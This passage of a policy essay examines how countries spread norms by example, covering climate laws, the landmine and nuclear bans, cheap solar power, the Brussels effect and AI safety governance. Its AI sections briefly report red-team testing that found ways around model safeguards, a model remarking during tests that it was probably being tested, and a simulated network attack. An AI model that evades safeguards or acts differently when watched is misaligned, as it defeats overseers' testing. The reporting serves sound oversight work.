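The total is about 23 units, more than the 20 the ten countries would have cut if they had all known the truth from the start. Hermalin's model also produces a higher total than if everyone had known the truth, because the leader's need to convince the others offsets some of her temptation to free-ride.

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people follow leaders because of the information their actions convey. Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, found that a leader's effort influenced followers more through reciprocity than through information. A leader could also convince followers by giving up part of her own earnings, but this did not work as a signal if the followers received the money. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling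 in voluntary contribution games*, found that leadership raised contributions when only the leader knew what they were worth but had no effect when everyone knew, which suggests that information mattered more than reciprocity.

If Potters and colleagues are right, a country cannot teach others much about the danger of climate change by cutting its emissions, because all governments can read the same IPCC reports. Governments know less about what climate policies cost. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and its emissions have fallen while its economy has grown. A finance minister elsewhere can learn from this that such a tax is affordable. However, one example can rarely show both that a policy is affordable and that the danger is serious, because the first requires the policy to cost little and the second requires it to cost a lot.

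AI developers have private knowledge because they test their systems before anyone else sees them. When OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October 2026, it gave up revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a warning alone. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its caution was due to the danger itself and how much to the risk of lawsuits.

### How a practice becomes a norm

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread between states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In the first stage, campaigners and a few governments persuade others that a practice is wrong. Few states change at this stage unless people at home demand it. If enough states accept the norm, others adopt it in a cascade, without much domestic pressure, because they want to be seen as legitimate members of international society. In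 the last stage, officials and soldiers follow the norm out of habit, and hardly anyone argues about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink reported that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. It also matters which states accept it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states. In one of their examples, a ban on landmines, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. France and Britain had come to support the ban by then, but the United States had not.

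The theory is hard to disprove because its defenders can always say, when a cascade fails to start, that a critical state was missing. It is more useful as a reminder that it matters which states support a norm, not only how many.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola et al., 2018) found a similar tipping point among individuals. The researchers formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In pairs, members looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in people who insisted on a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group or more, most of the others usually switched. Smaller minorities had little effect.

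Choosing a name is a coordination problem, so once enough people have switched, the rest benefit from following. Cutting emissions creates the opposite incentive, because each new member of a coalition makes staying out more attractive. In the ten-country model, an outsider's payoff rises from 11.5 to 65.5 as the coalition grows from two members to eight. The 25% figure therefore applies much better to technical standards, or to a treaty whose members restrict trade with outsiders, than to simple restraint.

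### From people to governments

There are other reasons these experiments may not predict what states do. The Zurich students risked about $21 each and decided only for themselves. A government has to satisfy a legislature, a budget office and perhaps a coal industry, and its successor may not share its preferences. The average person in a laboratory is also a reasonable guide to the group, but the average country is a poor guide to global emissions because China accounts for 32% of those from fossil fuels.

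Some of the differences between states and the students in these experiments make an example more powerful between states. Governments deal with each other for decades and know who did what, while the students were anonymous. States can also say what they expect in return, which players in many of these games could not. The experiments show that reciprocity and learning are possible, but they cannot show how strong either is between states.

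### Whether climate laws spread

Researchers can look for the effect directly by checking whether a country is more likely to pass a climate law after similar countries have done so. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2016) examined 66 jurisdictions in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* The number of climate laws in those jurisdictions rose from fewer than 40 in 1997 to almost 500 by the end of 2013, and they found that earlier laws elsewhere strongly predicted new ones. Countries also tended to pass more laws after hosting a UN climate summit, perhaps because a host wants to look like a leader.

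Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023), in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies*, found the same pattern for carbon prices. They then simulated how one country's carbon price could lead others to introduce their own. For most countries, the resulting emission cuts abroad could exceed the cuts at home. The induced change would then be above 1, higher than the estimate from reciprocity alone and close to the figure in the signalling example.

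It is hard to show that the earlier laws *caused* the later ones. If Denmark taxes carbon and a neighbour does the same three years later, the neighbour may have learned from Denmark, but wind turbines may also have become cheaper for both, or the same hot summer may have alarmed voters in both. Countries with close ties also tend to be alike, so they might have passed similar laws independently. Statisticians can adjust for income, trade and worldwide trends, but not for influences they have not measured. Some laws also spread without anyone admiring the example, because exporters must meet foreign rules to keep their customers, as often happens with EU rules.

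Even when one country's climate law leads another country to pass its own, the second law may achieve little. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, estimated that an additional climate law lowers a country's emissions per unit of output by 0.78% in the first three years and by 1.79% after that. A country that inspired ten such laws abroad would have helped reduce emissions but would still be exposed to climate change.

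### The landmine ban and the return of the mine

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is probably the best evidence that a norm can spread without the major powers. Canada and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries negotiated it outside the usual UN disarmament talks, where any major power could have blocked it. The United States, China, Russia and India are among the 35 states that have never joined or have since left, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

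Mine use still fell sharply. Around 1999, campaigners counted more than a dozen governments that had recently laid antipersonnel mines. By 2010 they could confirm only one, Myanmar. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about 9 a day in 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines, and that 32 have cleared all the contaminated land they knew of.

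The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because several wars ended in those years and many of its members had never used mines. States that comply also get most of the benefit themselves, because a mine usually kills people in the country where it lies. A state that clears its fields protects its own farmers whatever its neighbours do.

The United States partly changed its behaviour without joining the landmine ban treaty. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and laid almost none for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But its policy has changed with its presidents. Barack Obama restricted the use of mines outside Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Trump reversed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty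 Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the campaigners' annual report, cites visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

Russia's conduct did more damage to the norm. It has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022, and in the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, the first withdrawals in its history. None of the five reversed its decision, although Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) lists objections from at least 22 other members, the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general, more than 100 Nobel laureates and 80,000 petitioners.

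Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned purchase equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed. Ukraine is still a member but claims to have suspended the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and has made and used new mines, including some that drones drop. Recorded casualties reached 6,929 in 2025. Half were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, so the withdrawals did not cause the increase.

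Most of the norm has survived. The treaty still has 162 members, 157 of them report that they hold no stocks, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. But the five countries that left are all near Russia. They had given up mines when they saw little need for them, and they reversed that decision when Russia, which had never accepted the ban, threatened them. A state that breaks a norm can therefore also lead others to abandon it, and the states that fear it do so fastest.

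### A ban without the states that own the weapons

The UN adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, after a campaign modelled partly on the one against landmines. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let others station them on their territory.

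By December 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, more than a third of the world's states, so a cascade should be possible if numbers were enough. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted the first conference to review the treaty, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties expressed alarm that nuclear states were modernising their arsenals and developing new weapons.

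The president of the main campaign group argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers anyway. Britain had just opened an inquiry into how it treated its nuclear test veterans, and France had widened its compensation for people harmed by its own tests. The timing suggests some influence, but veterans in both countries had campaigned for decades, and neither measure reduces either country's nuclear arsenal.

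Nuclear weapons differ from landmines mainly in what the norm requires states to give up. An army can replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons, but nuclear-armed governments believe that nothing else would deter an attack as well. Most members of the nuclear ban treaty had already renounced nuclear weapons in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining required little further restraint from them and gave the nuclear powers nothing to reciprocate.

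### How small islands changed the target

Small island states emit less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, yet they have had more influence on climate law than many large countries. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, major emitters agreed to limit warming to 2°C. The islands, some of which could become uninhabitable with that much warming, campaigned for 1.5°C. At the Paris conference in 2015, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped assemble a group of more than 100 countries that came to include the EU and the United States. The resulting agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

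The islands could do this because UN climate talks work by consensus, so a determined group can threaten to withhold its agreement. They also asked for a goal rather than particular cuts from any country. Each country still chose its own target, so a large emitter could accept 1.5°C without closing a power station.

2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, down from the 3°C to 3.5°C projected around the time of the Paris Agreement. The stricter 1.5°C goal may have contributed to this improvement, for instance by encouraging governments to set dates for reaching net-zero emissions, but the falling price of solar panels and batteries also contributed.

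A second campaign began in 2019 with law students from the Pacific islands. They persuaded Vanuatu's government to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states owe each other over climate change. The UN General Assembly requested the opinion by consensus in 2023. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches it may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. They added that a government could be at fault for licensing or subsidising fossil fuels.

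The opinion is not binding, and no one can force a major power to obey it. The most important point for the islands is that the duty rests partly on customary law, which applies to states whether or not they belong to a particular treaty. The United States is therefore still bound by it after leaving the Paris Agreement. In practice, national judges are most likely to give the opinion force, but whether they do depends on how independent they are and how much weight they give to international law.

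### Santa Marta and the military AI pledge

Some governments, frustrated that other countries kept using the consensus rule to block progress, met without them. In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference in the coal port of Santa Marta on moving away from fossil fuels. Representatives of 57 countries came, including large producers such as Canada, Norway, Brazil and Angola. The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia stayed away, according to TAG24's *Fossil fuel exit talks wrap in Colombia*. India also stayed away.

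The conference produced no binding commitments. Participants set up a scientific panel and three working groups, according to Down To Earth's *Countries representing one-third of global GDP move to operationalise fossil fuel phase-down* (2026). The groups deal with national plans, debt and finance, and how producers and buyers could wind down the trade together. A joint wind-down could reduce the leakage that occurs when one producer closes its wells alone.

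The most concrete result was a French plan to stop using coal for power by 2027, oil by 2045 and gas by 2050, according to Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'*. But France had already intended to close its last coal plants by about 2027 and reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so it is unclear how much the conference changed.

Seven months later, Colombia had left the group it helped to found. Abelardo de la Espriella, who had promised to revive oil and gas exploration, replaced President Gustavo Petro in August. Petro had stopped awarding new exploration contracts. The new environment minister argued that limits on gas had caused shortages and pushed some industries to dirtier fuels, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Ireland and Tuvalu are taking over leadership of the group and plan a second conference for July 2027. The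 group has continued without Colombia, but that is easier for a group that requires so little of its members. Colombia's example now also includes a new government that blames its predecessor's restraint for shortages.

Support for norms on military AI has shrunk. In 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest blueprint for the responsible use of AI in war. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing, according to the Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

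The document had no legal force, but it was more specific than its predecessor, and a researcher who advised on the process said this made some governments uncomfortable. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but do not want to be more limited than their adversaries. Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed anyway, perhaps because a well-run army would follow most of the principles for its own sake. Keeping weapons under reliable control, for example, protects the army itself as well as others.

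### When a norm binds a power that never accepted it

How much a state must give up to comply explains much of the difference between these cases. The United States could do without most of its landmines, and for years it did. Russia saw a use for them in Ukraine and laid them on a vast scale. No nuclear power has given up its warheads because of a treaty it rejects. A norm seems to influence a major power most when that power has an acceptable substitute for what the norm forbids.

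A power may also comply with a more demanding norm if it needs something from the states that uphold it. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has never signed the treaty that bans such tests, yet it did not test again in the next quarter-century. One reason is that it wanted foreign uranium and reactors. In 2008 the countries that export them opened the trade to India, partly because it had promised to continue its moratorium on testing. Another test would have put that trade at risk. India may also have thought it had learned enough from its earlier tests.

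Shame alone has a weaker record, although it can work through people inside the country being shamed. An American president who wanted to restrict landmines could point to the treaty and to allies who had signed it, but the next president could ignore both. Such influence depends on elections, a free press and courts that can rule against the government, so it is likely to be weaker in China than in the United States.

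A norm against building the most powerful AI systems would meet few of these conditions. The United States and China regard such systems as a source of wealth and military strength, know of no substitute, and could hide at least some of the work. Norms that require less sacrifice from developers are more likely to spread, such as reporting accidents or admitting outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to do within days of Anthropic. Smaller countries that speak out on frontier AI, as the Nordic countries did in 2026, can help define such practices and make refusing them more embarrassing. To obtain restraint that requires a greater sacrifice, they would need to control something the US or Chinese government wants.

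## Making the better practice cheap for everyone

Governments give up a harmful practice more readily when they have an acceptable substitute, and even a fairly small country can help create one. If a country that causes 2% of the world's emissions stops emitting, the total falls by at most 2%. If it instead helps make a clean technology so cheap that everyone else emits 2% less, the total falls by nearly as much (98% × 2% = 1.96%), and the country can still cut its own emissions. Foreign buyers benefit from the cheaper product whether or not they admire the country's example or trust its promises.

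### How costs fall with experience

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles:

**cost = first cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)**

Grist (2011) put the learning rate for solar panels at 20%. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost to about 11% of its initial level (0.8¹⁰).

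Early doublings need few panels. If the world has made 1 gigawatt of panels (roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor), a country that buys one more gigawatt completes a doubling and lowers the cost by 20% for everyone. Once the world has made 1,000 gigawatts, the same purchase lowers the cost by only 0.03%. A small country therefore has the most influence at the start, when each panel is also most expensive.

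Forecasts based on learning curves depend heavily on the assumed learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. Suppose solar power costs four times as much as coal power. At a learning rate of 20%, closing the gap takes about 6.2 doublings, or 74 times the original cumulative output. At 15%, it takes 8.5 doublings, or 370 times. Greg Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, warns against relying on simple learning curves partly because of this sensitivity, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Solar Panels Became Cheap*.

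A learning curve also doesn't prove that sales caused the fall in cost. Cheaper silicon or state aid to factories can lower prices first, which then raises sales. Costs don't always fall with experience, either. Nuclear power stations became more expensive in the United States and France as builders completed more of them.

### What German consumers paid for

The United States pioneered solar research in the 1950s, and the American and Japanese governments supported the technology in the 1970s, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, an interview with Nemet. In 1994 Japan launched the first major subsidy programme for rooftop panels. Germany then created a much larger market. From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of new panels a fixed price for 20 years for the electricity they fed into the grid. The price was about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour,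 more than three times what households paid.

According to MacroPolo (2021), Germany raised this guaranteed price, known as a feed-in tariff, in 2004, and countries including Italy and Spain also adopted the policy. Nemet writes in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, his summary of the history on Econbrowser, that the German tariff quadrupled the market for panels. Germany also developed machines that automated panel production.

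Consumers paid the difference between the guaranteed prices and the market value of the electricity through a surcharge on their bills. The surcharge, which supported all renewable power, rose from about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 6.9 cents in 2017. At the 2017 rate, a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €240 before tax. In 2012 economists at the RWI research institute estimated that supporting the solar panels installed by then would cost over €100 billion across their 20-year contracts. Germany probably paid more than it had to, because many households gave little weight to income far in the future. One-off grants might have persuaded as many of them to install panels and cost about a third less.

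Germany got only a small direct cut in emissions for this money. Since 2005 the EU has limited the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry by issuing a fixed number of permits. When solar power replaced electricity from a German coal plant, the plant needed fewer permits, and a plant in Poland could use them instead. As long as the limit stayed the same, this leakage could offset nearly 100% of Germany's cut. The EU has since cancelled some surplus permits, and cheaper renewables may have made it easier to agree on lower limits. Still, the climate case for the German tariff rests mainly on its effect on the price of panels.

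### The move to China

Chinese entrepreneurs, most of whom had trained in Australia, built factories to supply this new demand. Their companies raised much of the money on Western stock markets and bought about $30 billion of machinery from Europe, the United States and Japan. China's share of the world's solar cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, while the market grew eighteen-fold, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020).

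The Chinese government also extended billion-dollar lines of credit to manufacturers after 2009. In 2011 it introduced its own feed-in tariff, which kept the factories busy when Germany cut its support and other countries imposed tariffs on Chinese panels. By 2013 China was the largest market as well as the largest producer.

Many German manufacturers could not compete. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. German consumers had paid for much of the early market, but most of the factory jobs went to China. The shift still helped the climate, because China's larger factories could make panels more cheaply. It also left the world dependent on China, which now makes about 85% of solar panels. Nemet told Inside Climate News that he doubts this can last, since countries that rely on solar power will want to make more of the equipment themselves.

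### How much German demand achieved abroad

Germany's contribution is hard to isolate because so many countries supported solar power. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, tried to isolate it by modelling 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. The average price of a panel fell by 75% over those years. Gerarden measured innovation by the share of sunlight a panel converts into electricity, because a more efficient panel needs less material for the same output.

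Gerarden estimates that if no country had subsidised solar power, buyers would have installed 51% fewer panels even if production costs had still fallen. The estimate rises to 78% when the model includes manufacturers' weaker incentive to innovate. Gerarden also modelled removing only the German subsidies. Of the additional panels that people installed because German demand had spurred innovation, 86% were outside Germany. The 86% covers only the effect of innovation, so it does not mean that every panel in Germany led to six more abroad.

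The size of the effect is uncertain. Better efficiency explains 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, and Gerarden reached the 78% figure by assuming that subsidies reduced other costs in the same proportion, which he calls "somewhat speculative". If subsidies affected only efficiency, counting innovation would raise their estimated benefits by 4%, instead of more than doubling them. The data also start ten years after the German law, so they miss the period when German demand probably mattered most. The finding that most of the benefit went abroad is more reliable, because most of the market was abroad.

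A rough calculation shows how valuable even a small acceleration could be. The world's solar output grew by 636 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (2026). If solar power had developed one year later everywhere, the world would have had that much less of it in 2025. Fossil-fuel plants making up the shortfall at 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have released about 0.38 billion tonnes, nearly two-thirds of Germany's annual emissions. Nobody knows how many years German demand saved, but a few would be enough for the effect abroad to exceed anything Germany could achieve by cutting its own emissions.

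### Where solar power now spreads by itself

Inside Climate News reports that the average price of a solar panel has fallen by another 75% since 2017. New solar plants produced electricity for about $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in Zawya's *$480bln fossil-fuel costs avoided by renewable energy boom in 2025* (2026). More than 90% of the large renewable plants that opened that year were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

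Some of the lowest solar power costs are in poorer countries. A megawatt-hour cost $35 in India and $37 in Brazil, compared with $65 in Germany, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. But it still cost $95 in Central America and the Caribbean.

Nemet says adoption is now faster in the global South than in rich countries. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024 without subsidies on Germany's scale. Many households, farms and factories bought them because grid power was expensive and unreliable, although some owners could also sell their surplus to the grid on generous terms. Africa's solar panel imports rose by about 60% in the year to June 2025.

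These buyers still benefit from Chinese support for manufacturers and from a price war that has pushed panel prices close to production cost. Zawya reports that investment in clean-technology factories halved between its 2023 peak and the end of 2025, and that component prices are rising. Solar power may therefore become somewhat more expensive for a while.

### Added to fossil fuels or replacing them

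Cheap solar power protects the climate only if people burn less fossil fuel because of it. Over the past decade, wind and solar power grew fivefold, but the use of coal, oil and gas also grew, by 6%, 9% and 21%, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in total energy demand in 2025. On these figures, much of the new clean energy has so far been used in addition to fossil fuels, not in place of them.

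Without it, however, fossil-fuel use would probably have grown more. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* estimates that the low-emission technologies installed since 2019 now avoid enough fossil-fuel use each year to meet all of Latin America's energy demand. Some of the additional energy went to people who previously had little or none, which benefits them even where it replaces no fossil fuel.

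Clean sources have begun to replace fossil fuels in electricity generation. In 2025 they produced 887 terawatt-hours more than the year before, while demand rose by 849, so fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2%, Argus Media reports. In China, solar output rose by 43% and coal power fell by 1.9%, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*. Fossil-fuel generation also fell in India.

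Slightly faster growth in electricity demand would have increased fossil-fuel generation in 2025. World demand grew by 2.8%. If it had grown by 3.5%, fossil-fuel plants would have had to produce nearly 200 terawatt-hours more than in 2024. Electricity is also only one source of emissions. Emissions from power generation fell by 0.9% in 2025, but total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%, according to *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*.

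World fossil emissions should dip in 2026, but much of that is due to the oil shock. CSIRO expects the emissions avoided through solar power, wind power and electric vehicles to grow by about 0.5 billion tonnes, offsetting two-thirds of the increase that rising demand would otherwise cause. About half of the avoided emissions are in China, the largest emitter, according to the Global Carbon Project, so the technology that German consumers helped make cheaper is now limiting emissions there.

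Cheap solar panels do less to close existing coal plants. A new solar plant competes with a new coal plant on the full cost of building and running each, but the owner of an old coal plant has already paid for it and can keep selling power as long as the price covers fuel and upkeep. The Energy Transitions Commission therefore sees retiring old plants, especially in Asia, as a growing part of the task. Carbon prices, regulations or payments to owners can close them sooner, and all are easier to introduce when the alternative is cheap.

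### What cheap safety would look like in AI

AI developers also have to pay for staff and computing power to test and protect their systems, and they may have to delay a release. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax, or safety tax. An actor that reduces it makes safety easier for every developer, including those it has no power to regulate.

The cost of running an AI safeguard can fall quickly. In January 2025 Anthropic published a method called constitutional classifiers, which uses separate AI systems to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, such as help with making weapons. The screening required about 24% more computing power, but a year later Anthropic described a version that required about 1% more. This is one company's account of one safeguard, and nobody has measured a learning curve for AI safety as a whole.

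A published method spreads more easily than a solar panel because copying it doesn't require another factory. But each developer still has to adapt the method to its own systems, and a company may withhold the details that make it work well.

Developers can share tests too. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Later that year Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to look for deception and other bad behaviour in models. Small companies and universities can use such tools instead of developing their own. But tests become less informative if models can detect them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often wrote during tests that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret.

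### The UK AI Security Institute

A public institute can provide tests that no single developer has enough reason to pay for. Britain set up the best-known one in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government put more emphasis on crime and national security.

Its staff test models, often before release, for abilities that could help someone hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons. They also try to get around the models' safeguards. The institute funds outside research on alignment and gives away Inspect, its software for writing and running tests, so any developer or government, in Britain or abroad, can use it.

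By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, but some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. These results show that safeguards can improve quickly, but not how much the institute contributed to the improvement.

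The institute depends on developers' cooperation because it has no legal right to see a model before release. Google gave it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after making the model public in March 2025, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro that November. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute's testers access more regularly.

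Both companies changed their safeguards as a result. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said one attack the institute found had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just patch them.

In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model to selected organisations. The same month, testers took six hours to find a general way around the protections meant to keep OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. OpenAI changed the protections, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because it had received a wrongly configured copy.

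No developer has publicly said that it cancelled or postponed a release because of the institute's findings. Some may have done so privately, since much of the testing is confidential. The major pauses of 2026 followed accidents at the companies. The public record suggests that the institute has made releases safer but has not decided whether they go ahead.

### Why cheap safety is not enough

The prize for being first stays the same even if precautions slow developers down less. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if each precaution slowed a team down only half as much, teams that did not know how skilled they were would take up to twice as many precautions. With five fully hostile teams, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%, but the teams would still give up the remaining precautions to gain an advantage. Developers may also cancel part of the benefit by going faster, as the laboratories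 in Gan's model do.

Some safety work speeds up development directly by making AI systems more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of how the systems behaved, partly to help them pursue what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI also used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose success later that year intensified the race to build better systems.

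Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, has argued that it was still worthwhile. He thinks it sped up AI development only modestly, because developers would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also thinks it prepared the ground for research on harder safety problems. His view is difficult to test, since nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the technique.

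Commercially useful safety methods spread without help, as cheap solar panels do, but they are also the most likely to speed up AI development. Methods that only prevent rare disasters are less likely to speed it up, but customers have little reason to pay for them, so governments or charities may have to fund the research.

Developers may not adopt such methods even when they are cheap. Solar panels can replace a coal plant, but a safety method usually has to be added to the system that poses the danger, like the filters that remove sulphur from a coal plant's smoke. Most power companies installed those filters because the law required them to. Such a law is easier to pass when the equipment is cheap and other companies have already shown that it works.

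## Using market access and trade charges to change conduct abroad

A safety law normally binds only companies in the country that passed it, but it also affects foreign companies that want to sell there. A government with a large market can set rules that all sellers must meet, wherever they are based, or charge for imports from countries that do less about a shared danger. Foreign companies and governments then have a selfish reason to change, even if the danger does not worry them.

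### The Brussels effect

In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring new phones to charge through a USB-C socket. Apple had used its own socket for a decade, but from 2023 its new iPhones had USB-C worldwide. In 2024 another EU law forced Apple to allow competitors' app stores, and this time it made the change only in the EU. It could limit the second change more easily because software can check where a customer lives, while making two kinds of phone is expensive.

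The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, set out when EU rules spread abroad in this way. Five conditions have to hold:

1. The market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave it.
2. The regulator has the staff and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can go to another country.
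5. Following one standard everywhere is cheaper or easier than making separate versions.

*The Brussels Effect*, Columbia Law School's summary of the article, distinguishes this process from treaties, which governments negotiate, and sanctions, which work by threat. The EU only has to regulate its own market, and companies then apply its rules elsewhere. In *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's later book, Patrin (2021) recalls regularly travelling to Japan as a consultant to tell manufacturers about new EU laws.

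Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. She calls it a "de jure" effect when other governments pass similar laws, as Brazil did with its 2018 law on personal data. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already pays to follow EU rules may want its local competitors to have to do the same. Laws passed by other governments also apply to companies that sell nothing in Europe, and those companies cannot stop following them when they become inconvenient.

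### How well the conditions fit frontier AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast both effects for parts of the EU's AI Act, two years before it became law. They also expected the EU's rules to have more influence abroad than those of the United States or China. But the five conditions don't hold equally well for frontier AI.

The EU market is probably large enough to influence developers abroad. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that made 20% of its sales in the EU would lose the same amount if it could not sell there for about 55 days (3% ÷ 20% = 0.15 of a year), so the power to keep a model off the market is a bigger threat than the fine. A country that accounted for 1% of the developer's sales would have little to threaten it with, and the developer might leave instead of complying.

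Enforcement is harder because regulators have to judge AI systems that even their makers only partly understand, and the people best able to do this work can earn far more at AI companies. The EU has a panel of 60 outside experts to help. Its rules are stricter than American federal law, although it has postponed some of them.

The mobility condition is only partly met. European customers cannot move, so a developer that wants to sell to them must meet EU rules wherever it trains its models. However, the rules mainly cover models on the EU market, and a developer can train a dangerous system in California and use it for its own research without selling it. The break-ins of summer 2026 all happened during tests.

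Whether developers follow one standard everywhere depends on what the rule requires. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer would train a second one for Europe, so people everywhere benefit if the EU requires better protection against model theft, or tests of whether the model can help make weapons. But developers can easily vary labels, content filters and release dates by country, as Apple does with its app stores.

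### The AI Act since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must look for serious risks and reduce them, test whether their models can be made to misbehave, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Releasing a model for anyone to download does not exempt a developer from these duties.

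In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office used one set to ask about safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

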